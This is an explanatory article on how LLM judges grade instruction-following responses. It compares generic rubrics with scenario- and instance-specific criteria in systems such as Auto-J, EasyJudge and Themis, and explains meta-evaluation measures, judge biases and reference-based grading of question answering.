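# Task-specific evaluation criteria for LLM judges of instruction-following responses

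## What does an LLM judge do when it grades a response?

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes a response to whatever a user types. An LLM judge is an LLM prompted or trained to grade such responses. Developers use judges to rank models and to catch a drop in quality before a release, and they can also use the scores to train new models.

LLM judges became popular because the alternatives do badly on open-ended text. A short program can grade a multiple-choice test but not a travel blog post about Hawaii, and the older automatic metrics, which count how many words a response shares with a reference text, are hardly better. Human readers can grade such a post, but they are slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made an early systematic case for using LLMs instead.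 They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, and compared them with the verdicts of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model.

Evaluators tell an LLM judge what makes a response good by giving it criteria, which are stated properties such as factual accuracy or appropriate tone. The criteria, along with any weights and descriptions of what each score means, make up a rubric. An evaluator can use the same rubric for every request or write a new one for each, and much of the research on judging criteria compares these two approaches.

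### Two senses of "instruction following"

The phrase "instruction following" has two meanings. In the wide sense, a response follows an instruction if it serves the whole request well by being correct, staying on the subject, and suiting the person who asked. In the narrow sense, it obeys the explicit constraints, which are requirements stated in the instruction, such as a length limit or a required format. One conversation in MT-Bench, the set of 80 two-turn questions that Zheng and colleagues wrote, involves both. The user first asks for an engaging blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Whether the rewrite obeys that constraint is a separate question from how engaging it is.

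Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) faced this conflict when they built *RewardBench 2*, a test set for judges and for reward models, which are models trained to output a quality score. One part of the set adds a constraint to each prompt, such as answering without the letter u. They saw no way to decide in advance whether a poor response that satisfies the constraint is better than a good one that misses it, so they designed the test to avoid that choice. They took all four candidate responses to a prompt from the same model, which keeps general quality roughly level, and dropped constraints severe enough to ruin the writing, such as one that required each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. Small programs then checked which responses complied. An evaluator who grades ordinary user requests can't avoid the choice this way, and somebody has to decide how much a broken constraint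 should lower the grade.

### One judging call, step by step

The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a judging call as a function that takes the type of grading, the criteria, the item to grade and, if there is one, a reference answer. The function returns a result, often with an explanation and sometimes with advice on how to improve the response.

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) reprints the full ratings prompt from RewardBench 2. Suppose the instruction is "What is the capital of Australia? Answer in one word" and the response is "Canberra". The evaluator's software copies both into the prompt template. Above them, the template asks the judge to be impartial and to consider "factors such as" helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge writes a short explanation, perhaps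 that the answer is right and respects the one-word limit, and then gives a whole number from 1 to 10. The number must come last because the software reads the last integer in the reply as the score. Lail and Markham allow up to three attempts when a reply does not end in a valid score.

An LLM judge's explanation can affect its score only if the explanation comes first, because a language model generates text from left to right. Some judges give no explanation. For example, the scoring prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) calls for only an integer from 0 to 100.

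The six qualities in the RewardBench 2 prompt form a generic rubric, meaning they stay the same for every instruction. Generic rubrics go back to MT-Bench, whose 2023 prompts list the same six qualities in nearly the same words. They are still in use. For example, the 0-to-100 prompt just mentioned lists helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness.

A judge using a generic rubric of this kind combines six qualities into one score, with no weights and no description of what separates a 4 from an 8. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, borrows terms from educational assessment to distinguish a holistic judgment like this one from an analytic rubric, which gives each quality its own score. In a holistic judgment, how much accuracy counts relative to creativity depends on the judge model. Zheng and colleagues list this among the limitations of their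 work.

### Three ways of grading

The Canberra example is single-response grading, in which the judge scores one response without comparing it to others. This takes only one call per response, but the scores are coarse. Malik and colleagues found that judges tend to give the same rating to several of the four candidates, and when Lail and Markham had GPT-5.4 score each candidate once, about a fifth of the examples ended in a tie.

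In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two responses to the same instruction and picks the better one or declares a tie. This suits small differences that are hard to express as a score. The number of comparisons grows quickly, from 15 per question for 6 models to 190 for 20 models. Pairwise comparison and single-response scoring don't always agree. Li and colleagues point out that a judge may score one response 5 and another 4, then prefer the second in a direct comparison. It may also prefer A to B and B to C, but C to A. On the first turn of MT-Bench, GPT-4's single scores and pairwise verdicts agreed 97% of the time when both produced a winner, but only 70% when ties were included.

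In reference-guided grading, the evaluator also gives the judge a reference answer, which is an example of a correct or good response. This works with either of the other methods. Zheng and colleagues show why it helps with a question about a customer who buys 5 books at $20, 3 at $30 and 2 at $45. GPT-4 gave the correct total of $280 when asked directly. When it judged two wrong answers, $115 and $295, it worked through the sum, wrote down $295 and declared the second answer correct. Its explanation looked orderly, but the wrong answer in the prompt had influenced its arithmetic. In 20 trials on maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times with the default prompt and 3 times with a reference. GPT-4 wrote the references itself, before seeing the candidate answers.

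References still help judges newer than those of 2023. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), adding a reference raised the average accuracy of single-response grading from 67.8% to 73.6% across 11 open models. *RAVEL* (2026) compares references with rubrics. When the task was to write a whole text, the judge's preferences matched human preferences 92% of the time with both in the prompt, 72% without the rubric and 56% without the reference.

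### Generic, scenario-specific and instance-specific criteria

The relevance of each criterion on the generic list depends on the instruction, as the question about Australia's capital and "Write a poem about autumn" show. For the poem, creativity is almost the whole point and accuracy hardly applies. Creativity is irrelevant to the question about the capital. Detail improves many poems, but the best possible answer about the capital is "Canberra", which has no detail at all. A judge that applied the list literally would mark that answer down for lack of depth and prefer one that broke the one-word limit by adding the city's history.

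A capable judge may well ignore the qualities that do not fit, and the words "factors such as" in the prompt allow this, but a score of 7 out of 10 alone does not show whether it did. Zheng and colleagues dropped the six qualities for maths and reasoning questions, where their prompts mention only correctness and helpfulness. Lail and Markham similarly argue that a maths judge should weigh correct reasoning above creativity, and a safety judge appropriate refusal above detail. They add one sentence to the generic list for each category of task and test the effect on RewardBench 2.

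Their added sentences are scenario-specific criteria. A scenario is a category of task, such as closed question answering or creative writing, and every instruction in the category gets the same criteria. An evaluator can go further and write instance-specific criteria, which serve one instruction only. Take the instruction "I weigh 50 kg and have a fever. How much acetaminophen can I take today? Answer in under 80 words." The rubric might look like this at each level:

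| Level | What the judge is to look for |
|---|---|
| Generic | Helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, level of detail |
| Scenario: medical advice | Includes all relevant clinical facts; makes clear when to see a doctor |
| Instance | Gives an acetaminophen dose suited to a weight of 50 kg; gives the daily maximum; stays under 80 words |

The last row is also a checklist, a rubric made of yes-or-no items.

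*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) contrasts two criteria in an acetaminophen example. One requires "all relevant clinical facts", so the judge has to know which facts are relevant. The other specifies what to look for, the dose for a 50 kg user. With specific criteria, the rubric's author has to supply the knowledge instead of the judge, and the expert work grows with the number of prompts.

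Criteria written for a single prompt can still be uninformative. *Judge Like Human Examiners* (2026) argues that many checklists consist of high-level questions without the concrete information that a good answer needs. For example, "Does the response give the right dose?" is specific to one prompt, but the judge still has to work out the right dose.

*RubricRAG* (2026) tests judges on medical questions with no rubric, with 5 fixed criteria, with 37 criteria that many questions share, and with criteria for the individual question. The 37 shared criteria are more specific than criteria for a scenario but less specific than criteria for a single instance.

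### How evaluators test a judge

Testing the judge itself is called meta-evaluation, and the simplest measure is accuracy. The evaluator collects pairs of responses in which one is known to be better and counts how often the judge picks it. If the judge grades responses one at a time, the response with the higher score counts as its pick. Random guessing gets 50% on pairs and 25% on RewardBench 2, where one of four responses is correct.

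"Known to be better" can mean that people preferred the response or that it is verifiably correct, and a judge can be good at identifying one and poor at identifying the other. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges on several test sets. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, ranked fifth on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, and twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels are based on objective correctness.

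If people have given scores instead of preferences, evaluators can compute the correlation between those scores and the judge's. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports two correlations alongside accuracy. Spearman's correlation compares each response's rank in the judge's scores with its rank in the human scores. Kendall's tau compares the number of pairs of responses that the judge and the humans put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders. Both range from −1 to 1. If people give four essays 1, 2, 3 and 4 points out of 5, and the judge gives them 6, 7, 8 and 9 out of 10, both correlations are 1, although the judge is far too lenient. This leniency doesn't matter if the evaluator only wants a ranking, but it is a serious problem if the pass mark is 6, because all four essays would pass.

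Raw agreement has a different weakness, which is that some of it comes about by chance. Suppose a person and a judge each mark the same 100 responses pass or fail. The person passes 80 and the judge passes 90. They both pass the same 75 and both fail the same 5, so they agree on 80 of the 100. But two markers who handed out passes at those rates without reading anything would also agree much of the time: on a pass in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases and on a fail in 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, or 74% altogether. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the judge has covered:

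κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.23

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. If a person passed 80 of 100 responses, a judge that passed all 100 would agree with the person 80% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

On MT-Bench, the judges that Norman and colleagues tested had raw agreement of 79% to 85% with the human labels but kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement, their explanation for the gap, can account for only part of it, because with three possible verdicts and a chance rate of one third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Ties probably explain much of the rest, since the raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie. Zheng and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On first-turn questions, with ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with people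 85% of the time and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, those figures fall to 66% and 63%, which correspond to kappas of roughly 0.49 and 0.45 at a chance rate of one third. A middling kappa on MT-Bench therefore partly reflects how often people disagree about which of two chatbot answers is better.

Two known biases can distort a judge's verdicts. Position bias is the tendency to favour a response because it comes first or second in the prompt. Length bias, often called verbosity bias, is the tendency to favour the longer response even when the extra words add nothing.

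Position bias and length bias have both changed since 2023. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the order of two responses and counted how many verdicts changed beyond those that change when the same prompt is sent again. The swap changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts for five LLM judges from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for two older judges. The 2026 judges also marked padded responses down, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded them. Judges have more difficulty when the responses are close. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges, most of them from 2024 and 2025, choose between very similar news summaries. The longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs, and 57% when all summaries were held to the same length budget. Even then, swapping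 the order reversed between 24% and 53% of the verdicts, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. The precaution from Zheng and colleagues therefore still applies, which is to ask the judge in both orders and count a win only if the same response wins both times.

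## How do evaluators define scenarios and give each its own criteria?

An evaluator who wants different criteria for poems and factual questions has to tell the two apart, often for thousands of instructions. The evaluator first lists the scenarios, each with a name and a short description, and then writes criteria for each one. These two steps happen once. Then, for each instruction, a classifier (usually another language model) picks a scenario from the list, software copies that scenario's criteria into the judge's prompt, and the judge grades the response.

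The classifier would label the earlier request for a poem about autumn as creative writing and the question about Australia's capital as closed question answering. It takes only the instruction as input, so all responses to the same instruction get the same criteria.

### Three lists of scenarios

Auto-J, a judge from 2023, has the longest list of the three compared here. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, defined 58 scenarios and wrote 332 criteria for them by hand. Song lyrics, cooking recipes, job applications and blog posts each have their own scenario, and one called "others" covers the rest. In the project's code repository, GAIR-NLP's *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (2023), the file for a scenario loads a block of basic criteria that several scenarios share, such as accuracy and text quality, and adds some of its own. The planning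 scenario has six shared criteria and six of its own. Every criterion in the files also has a numerical weight, but the team abandoned the weights and left them out of the prompt.

*EasyJudge* (Li and Sun, 2024) takes a similar approach, with 50 scenarios and 134 criteria (139 in the introduction). Each scenario uses 8 to 10 criteria, so each criterion serves about three or more scenarios on average. Users pick the scenario in a graphical interface. If they pick none, EasyJudge applies ten default criteria. Users can also build their own list from a menu of 40 criteria instead of using a ready-made one.

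Themis is the most recent of the three and has far fewer scenarios. Hu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model*, started with 15 and settled on 10:

- closed, open and maths-related question answering
- creative writing, informative and professional writing, and rewriting
- translation, reading comprehension, role-playing and programming

A person drafted a list of criteria, a language model suggested changes and then produced a revised version, and a person edited the result. The final list had 81 criteria.

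| | Auto-J (2023) | EasyJudge (2024) | Themis (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 58 | 50 | 10 |
| Criteria | 332 | 134 | 81 |
| Size of the judge, in parameters | 13 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
| Who picks the scenario at grading time | Nobody | The user | A classifier |
| Criteria in the judge's prompt | No | Yes | Yes |

Hu and colleagues defend their list of ten scenarios by noting that it covers 11 of the 12 use cases in Meta's evaluation of its Llama 3 models. This overlap shows that the list is conventional, but it isn't evidence that ten scenarios work better than 58 or that these ten need different criteria.

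### What the criteria contain

These are Themis's criteria for three of its scenarios, with the most important first:

| | Closed question answering | Open question answering | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accuracy | Accuracy | Originality |
| 2 | Relevance | Relevance | Emotional expression |
| 3 | Harmlessness | Cultural sensitivity | Creativity |
| 4 | Completeness | Information richness | Cultural sensitivity |
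| 5 | Source credibility | Clarity | Text coherence |
| 6 | Clarity and structure | User engagement | Stylistic adaptability |
| 7 | Timeliness | Empathy | Imagery and language |
| 8 | Adaptability to user level | Constructive feedback | User-friendliness |

Each criterion has a name and a one-sentence description, and the descriptions differ more than the names do. "Accuracy" appears in seven of the ten lists. For closed questions it means agreement with the facts, and for maths it covers every step of the working as well as the result. For reading comprehension it means agreement with the supplied text, even if the text is wrong or out of date. For example, if a passage gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, "Sydney" is the accurate answer.

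The criteria for closed and open question answering nearly contradict each other. The relevance criterion for closed questions favors answers without unnecessary information or background, while the information richness criterion for open questions rewards background the user did not request. The earlier question about acetaminophen fits both scenarios. It calls for professional knowledge and has a standard answer, which matches Themis's description of a closed question, but it also asks for advice, which the description of open questions explicitly mentions. The classifier's choice of scenario could therefore determine whether a paragraph on when to see a doctor raises or lowers the answer's score.

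The creative writing list has no criterion for obeying explicit constraints. A judge that used only this list could give full marks to a well-written 300-word poem when the user asked for 50 words. Auto-J's shared block includes a criterion that covers this, requiring the response to follow all key instructions and constraints, including word counts and formats.

Auto-J's planning scenario shows how criteria can be more concrete when a scenario is narrow. A plan should set out its objectives, tasks and timeline, propose realistic steps, include some creative ideas, and cover "logistics, budget, promotion, and participant engagement". Two more criteria cover structure and layout. The mention of promotion suggests the writer had a public event in mind, although the scenario also includes requests for a holiday itinerary.

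### From the criteria to a score

Themis's prompt begins with the name and definition of the scenario, followed by the criteria in descending order of importance. The judge gets no other guidance on how to weight them. The prompt then describes five score levels. A response gets a 1 if its flaws are so serious that no user should see it, a 3 if its strengths outweigh its weaknesses, a 4 if it has only minor problems, and a 5 if it strictly meets the criteria in every respect. If the evaluator supplies a reference answer, it sets the standard for a 4, and a response has to be better than the reference to get a 5.

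After the instruction and the response come four steps for the judge:

1. Recall the criteria and read the response carefully.
2. Pick out the criteria that matter most for this instruction and response.
3. Add any other important criteria that the list lacks.
4. Score each of the chosen criteria from 1 to 5, then weight these scores into an overall score.

Steps 2 and 3 let the judge change the scenario's list of criteria. It can add the 50-word limit to the creative writing criteria, or skip source credibility when the task doesn't require sources. But the judge may then use different criteria for two responses to the same instruction, which makes their scores harder to compare.

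The output format is also hard to reconcile with step 4. The judge must give the overall score before listing strengths and shortcomings with a score for each, so the overall score can't be based on the criterion scores unless the model worked those out beforehand in reasoning that the reply doesn't show. Still, the overall score tends to match the criterion scores. When Hu and colleagues trained a simple regression model to predict the overall score from the criterion scores, its average error was 0.12 points.

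An example in the paper's appendix shows how much still depends on the judge. A user asks which is greater, 9.11 or 9.9. The response correctly works out that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, then concludes that 9.11 is the greater number. Four judges received the same prompt with the same seven maths criteria, accuracy first:

| Judge | Overall score | What it made of the error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | Gave accuracy a 1 and let that decide the overall score |
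| Themis | 2 | Gave accuracy a 1, but clarity a 4 |
| Qwen-max | 3 | Called it a core error, but gave credit for the clear steps |
| Qwen-14B | 4 | Missed it and gave accuracy a 5 |

Qwen-14B, the untrained model from which the team built Themis, missed the mistake, and no list of criteria would have changed that. Qwen-max, a larger model from the same Alibaba family, found the mistake but gave it too little weight. A stricter rule in the prompt, such as a maximum score of 2 for any wrong final answer, might have fixed this. Themis also marked the response down for not offering several methods of solution, because "methodological diversity" is on the list of maths criteria, even though its evaluation included the caveat that such a simple question may not need them.

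### Training a judge on scenario criteria

Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 grade responses with these prompts, then trained Themis, the smaller model, to imitate its evaluations. Collections of real user instructions may not contain enough examples for every scenario, so the researchers generated 21,974 instructions by machine. For seven scenarios, a model wrote questions based on Wikipedia text. For maths, programming and reading comprehension, a model wrote test questions in the role of an examiner or recruiter. Five language models of varying strength answered the instructions, and the training used about 14,000 graded examples.

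Themis learned GPT-4's biases as well as its grading skills. An early version gave far too many 4s, which the team traced to the training data, where about 56% of the single-response grades were 4s. Removing some of those 4s reduced the average error from 1.07 to 0.91 points on a five-point scale.

The team also trained ten separate judges, each on 800 examples from a single scenario. All ten did better overall than the untrained model. Training on examples from informative and professional writing improved grading in every scenario, but training on translation or programming examples made a judge worse at grading that same scenario. The team blames this decline on flaws in the machine-written data. Whatever the cause, the results give little reason to think that each scenario needs its own trained judge.

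### What happens when an instruction lands in the wrong scenario?

Themis uses a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier to identify each instruction's scenario. Hu and colleagues trained it on 18,874 hand-labelled instructions. Its prompt lists the ten scenarios with their descriptions, and the classifier outputs one name, or "default" if it can't choose. On 683 real user instructions that were not in its training data, it agreed with the human label 93.1% of the time. Judging by the responses that people scored, however, about 44% of this test set consists of closed questions, and it has no rewriting or programming tasks, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier recognises those two scenarios.

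Auto-J's 2023 classifier correctly classified 72.6% of 623 instructions, making about 171 errors. It had roughly six times as many categories as Themis and about 40 training examples for each, compared with almost 1,900 for Themis. Such errors are the main drawback of a fine-grained list, though some are probably harmless, since a blog post classified as a personal essay may keep many of the same criteria. With ten broad scenarios, errors are rarer, but each one can replace most of the rubric with criteria for the wrong scenario.

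The documentation for Alibaba Cloud's judging service, which grew out of Themis, appears to show such an error. In *API call examples* (2026), a user supplies the first line of a couplet, "To climb the mountain, reach the peak", and asks for the second. The response is "To cross the river, find the creek." The task looks like creative writing, but the judge applies Themis's criteria for closed questions, including accuracy, relevance, harmlessness, completeness and source reliability. It counts the lack of a source as a weakness and gives the line 2 out of 5.

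A second call on the same page compares the line about the creek with "To chase the dream, grasp the star." The judge writes that couplets don't normally need sources, yet still scores both lines 4 out of 5 for source reliability. It marks timeliness as not applicable and declares a tie at 4 points each, which is two points more than the line about the creek got in the first call. The judge never compares the imagery or rhythm of the two lines. The choice of scenario has some basis, because some traditional couplets have an accepted second line, but its criteria do little to distinguish these two lines.

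Some instructions belong in two scenarios, but a classifier that returns a single name has to drop one of them. For example, if a request for a poem that explains how vaccines work is classified as creative writing, the judge gets no criterion for accuracy, and if it is classified as open question answering, the judge gets none for imagery or originality. Themis's third step allows the judge to add the missing criteria but doesn't require it to. None of the three designs merges the lists of two scenarios, which would be an obvious thing to try.

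One way to limit the damage from misclassification is to let users choose the scenario themselves. According to Alibaba Cloud's API reference, *API功能说明*, the service classifies a question only when the user leaves the scenario field empty. Users can instead name one of 12 built-in scenarios or write their own description and criteria. Alibaba Cloud's *Activate and experience the service online* (2026) describes a preview that displays the whole prompt, so an evaluator can at least see which criteria the judge received.

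Another approach is to write exceptions into the criteria. Auto-J's accuracy criterion does not apply when the user wants an opinion, and its information richness criterion does not apply when the user wants a short answer. *PReMISE* (2026) gives an example for code. The original criterion scores a code solution from 1 to 5 for completeness and correctness. The revised one adds an "applicability gate", which sets the score to 0 if the prompt does not request code. In a pairwise comparison, both responses to such a prompt would get 0, so the criterion could not favour either.

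### Auto-J and the family email

Li and colleagues use a request for an email to illustrate what Auto-J learned. The user wants to tell the family that flights are booked for Thanksgiving, arriving on November 22 and leaving on the 30th. The first response has the subject line "Exciting News: Flights Booked for Thanksgiving!", opens with "I hope this email finds you all doing well!", hints at surprises and mentions an attached itinerary. The second begins "Hi everyone", gives the dates, asks whether to bring anything and offers to help with meals or activities. The human label marks the second response as better.

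Auto-J's choice matched the human label. It compared the emails on purpose, tone, body, personalisation and information richness, and judged the casual tone better suited to a family. ChatGPT, using the generic list of six qualities, chose the "Exciting News" version for its enthusiasm, detail and itinerary. LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, the base model for Auto-J, made the same choice as ChatGPT and judged formal language appropriate for a family email. The choices of PandaLM, Vicuna and WizardLM also did not match the human label.

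Judges with no criterion for tone had to decide what tone a family email should have, and most decided badly. However, GPT-4 had the same generic list of criteria as ChatGPT and still chose the "Hi everyone" version because it was more considerate. A strong enough judge did not need a tone criterion in this case, which the team selected to show Auto-J's strengths.

Auto-J's reasoning was also flawed, because it praised its preferred email for including the travel dates, which both emails include. None of the seven judges objected to the attached itinerary, although the user had not mentioned an attachment. General criteria for emails are unlikely to cover that problem, but a criterion written for this request could have, such as "adds no facts that the user did not supply".

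### When criteria in the prompt do harm

Auto-J judged the emails without any criteria in its prompt. Li and colleagues had used the criteria to collect GPT-4's judgments, but they had problems both times they put the criteria in a prompt.

The prompt for pairwise comparisons included the criteria, but GPT-4 was free to ignore any that did not distinguish the two responses. In early experiments with single-response grading, the criteria made GPT-4 perform worse because it commented only on what was listed, though the paper gives no figures for this. The team therefore had GPT-4 write one critique of each response with the criteria and one without, then merge the two in a third call and rate the response from 1 to 10.

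The paper illustrates this with a response to the request "give me a trip plan for 5 days in France" that covers only four days. Both critiques mentioned the missing day, but only the one written without criteria mentioned that the journey from Paris to the Riviera would use up much of day 4. The critique written with criteria listed the lack of a timetable, a budget and unusual destinations, all of which follow from the planning criteria. The merged critique included nearly all of these points, and the response scored 5 out of 10. Some of the criteria-based complaints are fair, but the user never asked for a budget, while the long journey is a real flaw in this plan.

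The second problem appeared when the team trained its own judge. Early versions that received the criteria in their input did badly and often only paraphrased them. The team therefore removed the criteria from the training examples but kept GPT-4's judgments, so that Auto-J would learn the criteria from how GPT-4 applied them. As a result, Auto-J also needs no classifier when it grades, and classification errors can affect it only through the training data. However, an evaluator who disagrees with one of the 332 criteria can't edit it in the prompt, because the prompt doesn't include them.

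Themis does receive the criteria in its prompt, and Hu and colleagues may have found a way around the paraphrasing problem. Their first users wanted to supply their own criteria, so the team varied the training prompts by adding more than 2,400 reworded criteria, dropping some criteria at random and changing the rating scales. Themis's agreement with human scores rose slightly on both of the team's test sets. The team's explanation is that repeating a fixed prompt thousands of times encourages a model to memorise it.

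### Do the criteria account for the judges' results?

All three judges scored well for their size. Auto-J agreed with people on 55% of 1,392 pairs, where a verdict counted only if it stayed the same after the two responses swapped places. LLaMA-2-13B-Chat agreed on 30%. But Auto-J was also trained on more than 4,000 of GPT-4's judgments, and this alone could explain the difference. GPT-4 reached 62% on the same pairs with the generic list of six qualities. The paper does not report GPT-4's score on them with the scenario criteria, which would show the criteria's effect. EasyJudge's results don't isolate that effect either. It beat Auto-J by 71.8% to 71.5% on one pairwise test set, but the two judges differ in their underlying model and training data as well as their criteria.

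Themis was a clear improvement on Qwen-14B. Hu and colleagues measured agreement with human scores, giving full credit for an exact match and a quarter credit for a one-point difference. On the real user instructions, Themis scored 0.56, Qwen-14B 0.37 and GPT-4 0.60. Every judge in this comparison received the same scenario prompts, so the gain over Qwen-14B comes from training. The human annotators also used the same criteria, so the results show how well Themis agrees with people who apply them. They don't show whether those people would have preferred the same responses without the criteria.

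A clean test would keep the judge and the responses fixed and change only the criteria, as Lail and Markham do with their added sentences. None of the three papers does this, but one of Auto-J's additional experiments comes fairly close. Li and colleagues trained a version of the judge on the final verdicts for the same pairs, without GPT-4's explanations. Since the criteria reach Auto-J only through those explanations, this version could not learn them. It too agreed with people about 55% of the time. The criteria may still have influenced which pairs it learned from, because the team had discarded every pair on which GPT-4, with the criteria in its prompt, disagreed with the human label.

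## How is question answering graded, and when does the judge need a reference answer?

Evaluators usually call a question closed if it has one right answer and open if it has many good ones, though they don't all separate the two in the same way. For a closed question such as "What is the capital of Australia?", the judge mostly has to check whether the response gives the right answer. Two responses to an open question, such as "What should I look for when buying a car?", could have almost nothing in common and both deserve full marks.

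For Themis, the judge with ten scenarios, a closed question has a standard answer. *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to grade 11 kinds of task, calls a question closed if it comes with a text that contains the answer, and open if it comes without one. Its open questions include "Do tomatoes contain MSG?", which would be closed under Themis's definition. A result about "open questions" from one project may therefore not apply to the other.

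### What makes an answer good?

Evaluators mostly look for five things in an answer: correctness, support from the source, completeness, no false additions, and directness. Suppose a user pastes in an article about Canberra and asks when Parliament moved there. "1927" is correct, and it is supported if the article gives that date. It would be incomplete if the user had also asked why Parliament moved. "1927, the year the city was founded" gives the right date but adds a false claim, because the city was founded in 1913. An answer that gives the date only after three paragraphs of history isn't direct.

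How much each criterion matters depends on the question. When the user supplies a text, the most important criterion is whether that text supports the answer. For a general-knowledge question, the judge has to rely on what it learned in training or on a reference answer. Completeness is harder to define for open-ended questions, because nobody can list everything that a good answer about buying a car might mention.

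A mathematical question has one right result, but the working matters too. Themis has seven criteria for maths:

1. accuracy, in the result and in every step
2. clarity
3. efficiency, meaning a solution as concise as possible
4. adherence to the instructions
5. correct formatting of symbols and formulas
6. several methods of solution where possible, with their advantages and disadvantages
7. a structure that gives the answer first, then the steps, then key points or common mistakes

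These criteria suit a textbook better than a chatbot. For "What is 17 × 6?", the answer "102" does best on the third criterion, but a short lesson on multiplication would score higher on the sixth and seventh.

Pairwise comparison can hide the fact that both responses are wrong. HREF's instructions to its human annotators include an example in which two responses try to compute the average of 1, 3, 5, 6 and 9, which is 4.8. One response gives 5 and the other 4.75, and annotators should choose 4.75 because it is closer. That is a reasonable way to pick a winner, but to measure how often a model gets its sums right, an evaluator has to grade each response separately against the correct answer.

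### Checking a short answer against a reference

The simplest grader of this kind gives a yes or a no. *AMA-Bench* (2026) tests how well AI agents remember what happened earlier in a long task. Its judge, the open model Qwen3-32B, decides whether an agent's answer is correct given the reference answer. On 300 answers from GPT-5.2, the judge's verdict matched the human label 92.67% of the time. The human annotators also saw the reference answer, so this figure measures how well the judge compares an answer with a reference, and errors in the references would not lower it.

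A yes-or-no grade treats a half-finished answer and a false one alike. *Fin-RATE* (2026), which asks questions about the reports that US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, uses four labels:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Correct | Fully accurate and complete |
| Partial | No factual errors, but key information is missing |
| Incorrect | Contains factual errors or contradictions |
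| Failure | Off-topic, irrelevant or empty |

Only the first label counts towards a model's main score, but the others show developers what to fix. A model with many partial answers needs to find more of the evidence, while one with many incorrect answers is inventing or misreading it. Three judges from different developers (GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B) grade each answer.

Fin-RATE requires its judges to grade against the reference answer or the supplied context, even when outside knowledge contradicts it. This makes sense for company accounts, where a judge might otherwise rely on last year's revenue or a figure that the company later corrected. However, a correct answer fails whenever the reference is wrong.

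A judge needs a reference or a source when the answer lies in an agent's own history or a particular filing. It can try to grade general-knowledge answers without one, but a good average can hide its mistakes. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found that a judge can agree well with people overall and still do badly on questions it can't answer itself. They recommend giving the judge a correct reference written by a person. With better references, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with human annotators more closely than GPT-4o did with machine-written references.

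A judge that can answer a question can still misgrade a response to it. In the MT-Bench example, GPT-4 could work out the price of the books, but it accepted a wrong total after reading one in a response. A reference answer therefore helps both when the judge can't answer the question and when a wrong response could mislead it.

### Splitting a long answer into claims

A long answer is usually partly right and partly wrong. One way to grade it is to split it into separate claims and measure precision and recall. Precision is the proportion of claims that are correct, and recall is the proportion of the needed information that the answer includes.

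Suppose a user asks why Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the reference answer makes four points. Sydney and Melbourne both wanted to be the capital. The constitution placed it in New South Wales. It had to be at least 100 miles from Sydney. Parliament would sit in Melbourne until the new capital was ready. A response makes these five claims:

| Claim in the response | Does the reference support it? |
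|---|---|
| Sydney and Melbourne competed to be the capital | Yes |
| The constitution required a site in New South Wales | Yes |
| Parliament met in Melbourne in the meantime | Yes |
| Walter Burley Griffin designed the city | No |
| The city dates from 1813 | No |

The reference supports three of the five claims, so precision is 3/5 = 0.60. The response covers three of the four points in the reference and leaves out the 100 miles, so recall is 3/4 = 0.75. Of the two unsupported claims, one is true but missing from the reference (Griffin did design Canberra), and the other gives a date that is wrong by a century. Precision against a reference counts both as failures.

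An evaluator who wants one number can combine precision (P) and recall (R) into an F-score. F1 gives them equal importance, and F2 leans towards recall:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 0.90 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R) = 2.25 / 3.15 ≈ 0.71

In *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025) turned this into DeCE, a method for grading legal answers. Their reference answers, written by attorneys, separate required information from helpful information, such as additional court cases that support the same point. A judge model splits the response into claims and checks each against the whole reference answer to measure precision. Separately, it turns the required information into a checklist and checks the response against it to measure recall. Omitting a merely helpful case therefore doesn't lower a response's recall, but citing one can still count toward its precision.

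In the paper's example, about expert affidavits in Minnesota malpractice suits, the reference supports four of the response's six claims, for a precision of 0.67. The response meets three of the four criteria, for a recall of 0.75.

The judge model drafts these checklists, so no lawyer has to write them from scratch. It wrote 979 criteria for 224 questions, an average of between four and five per question. Experts who reviewed them changed 11.95% of the criteria, discarded 0.7% and added 2.0%. They accepted the whole checklist unchanged for 54.5% of the questions. Most of the work is in the reference answer, which somebody has to write first.

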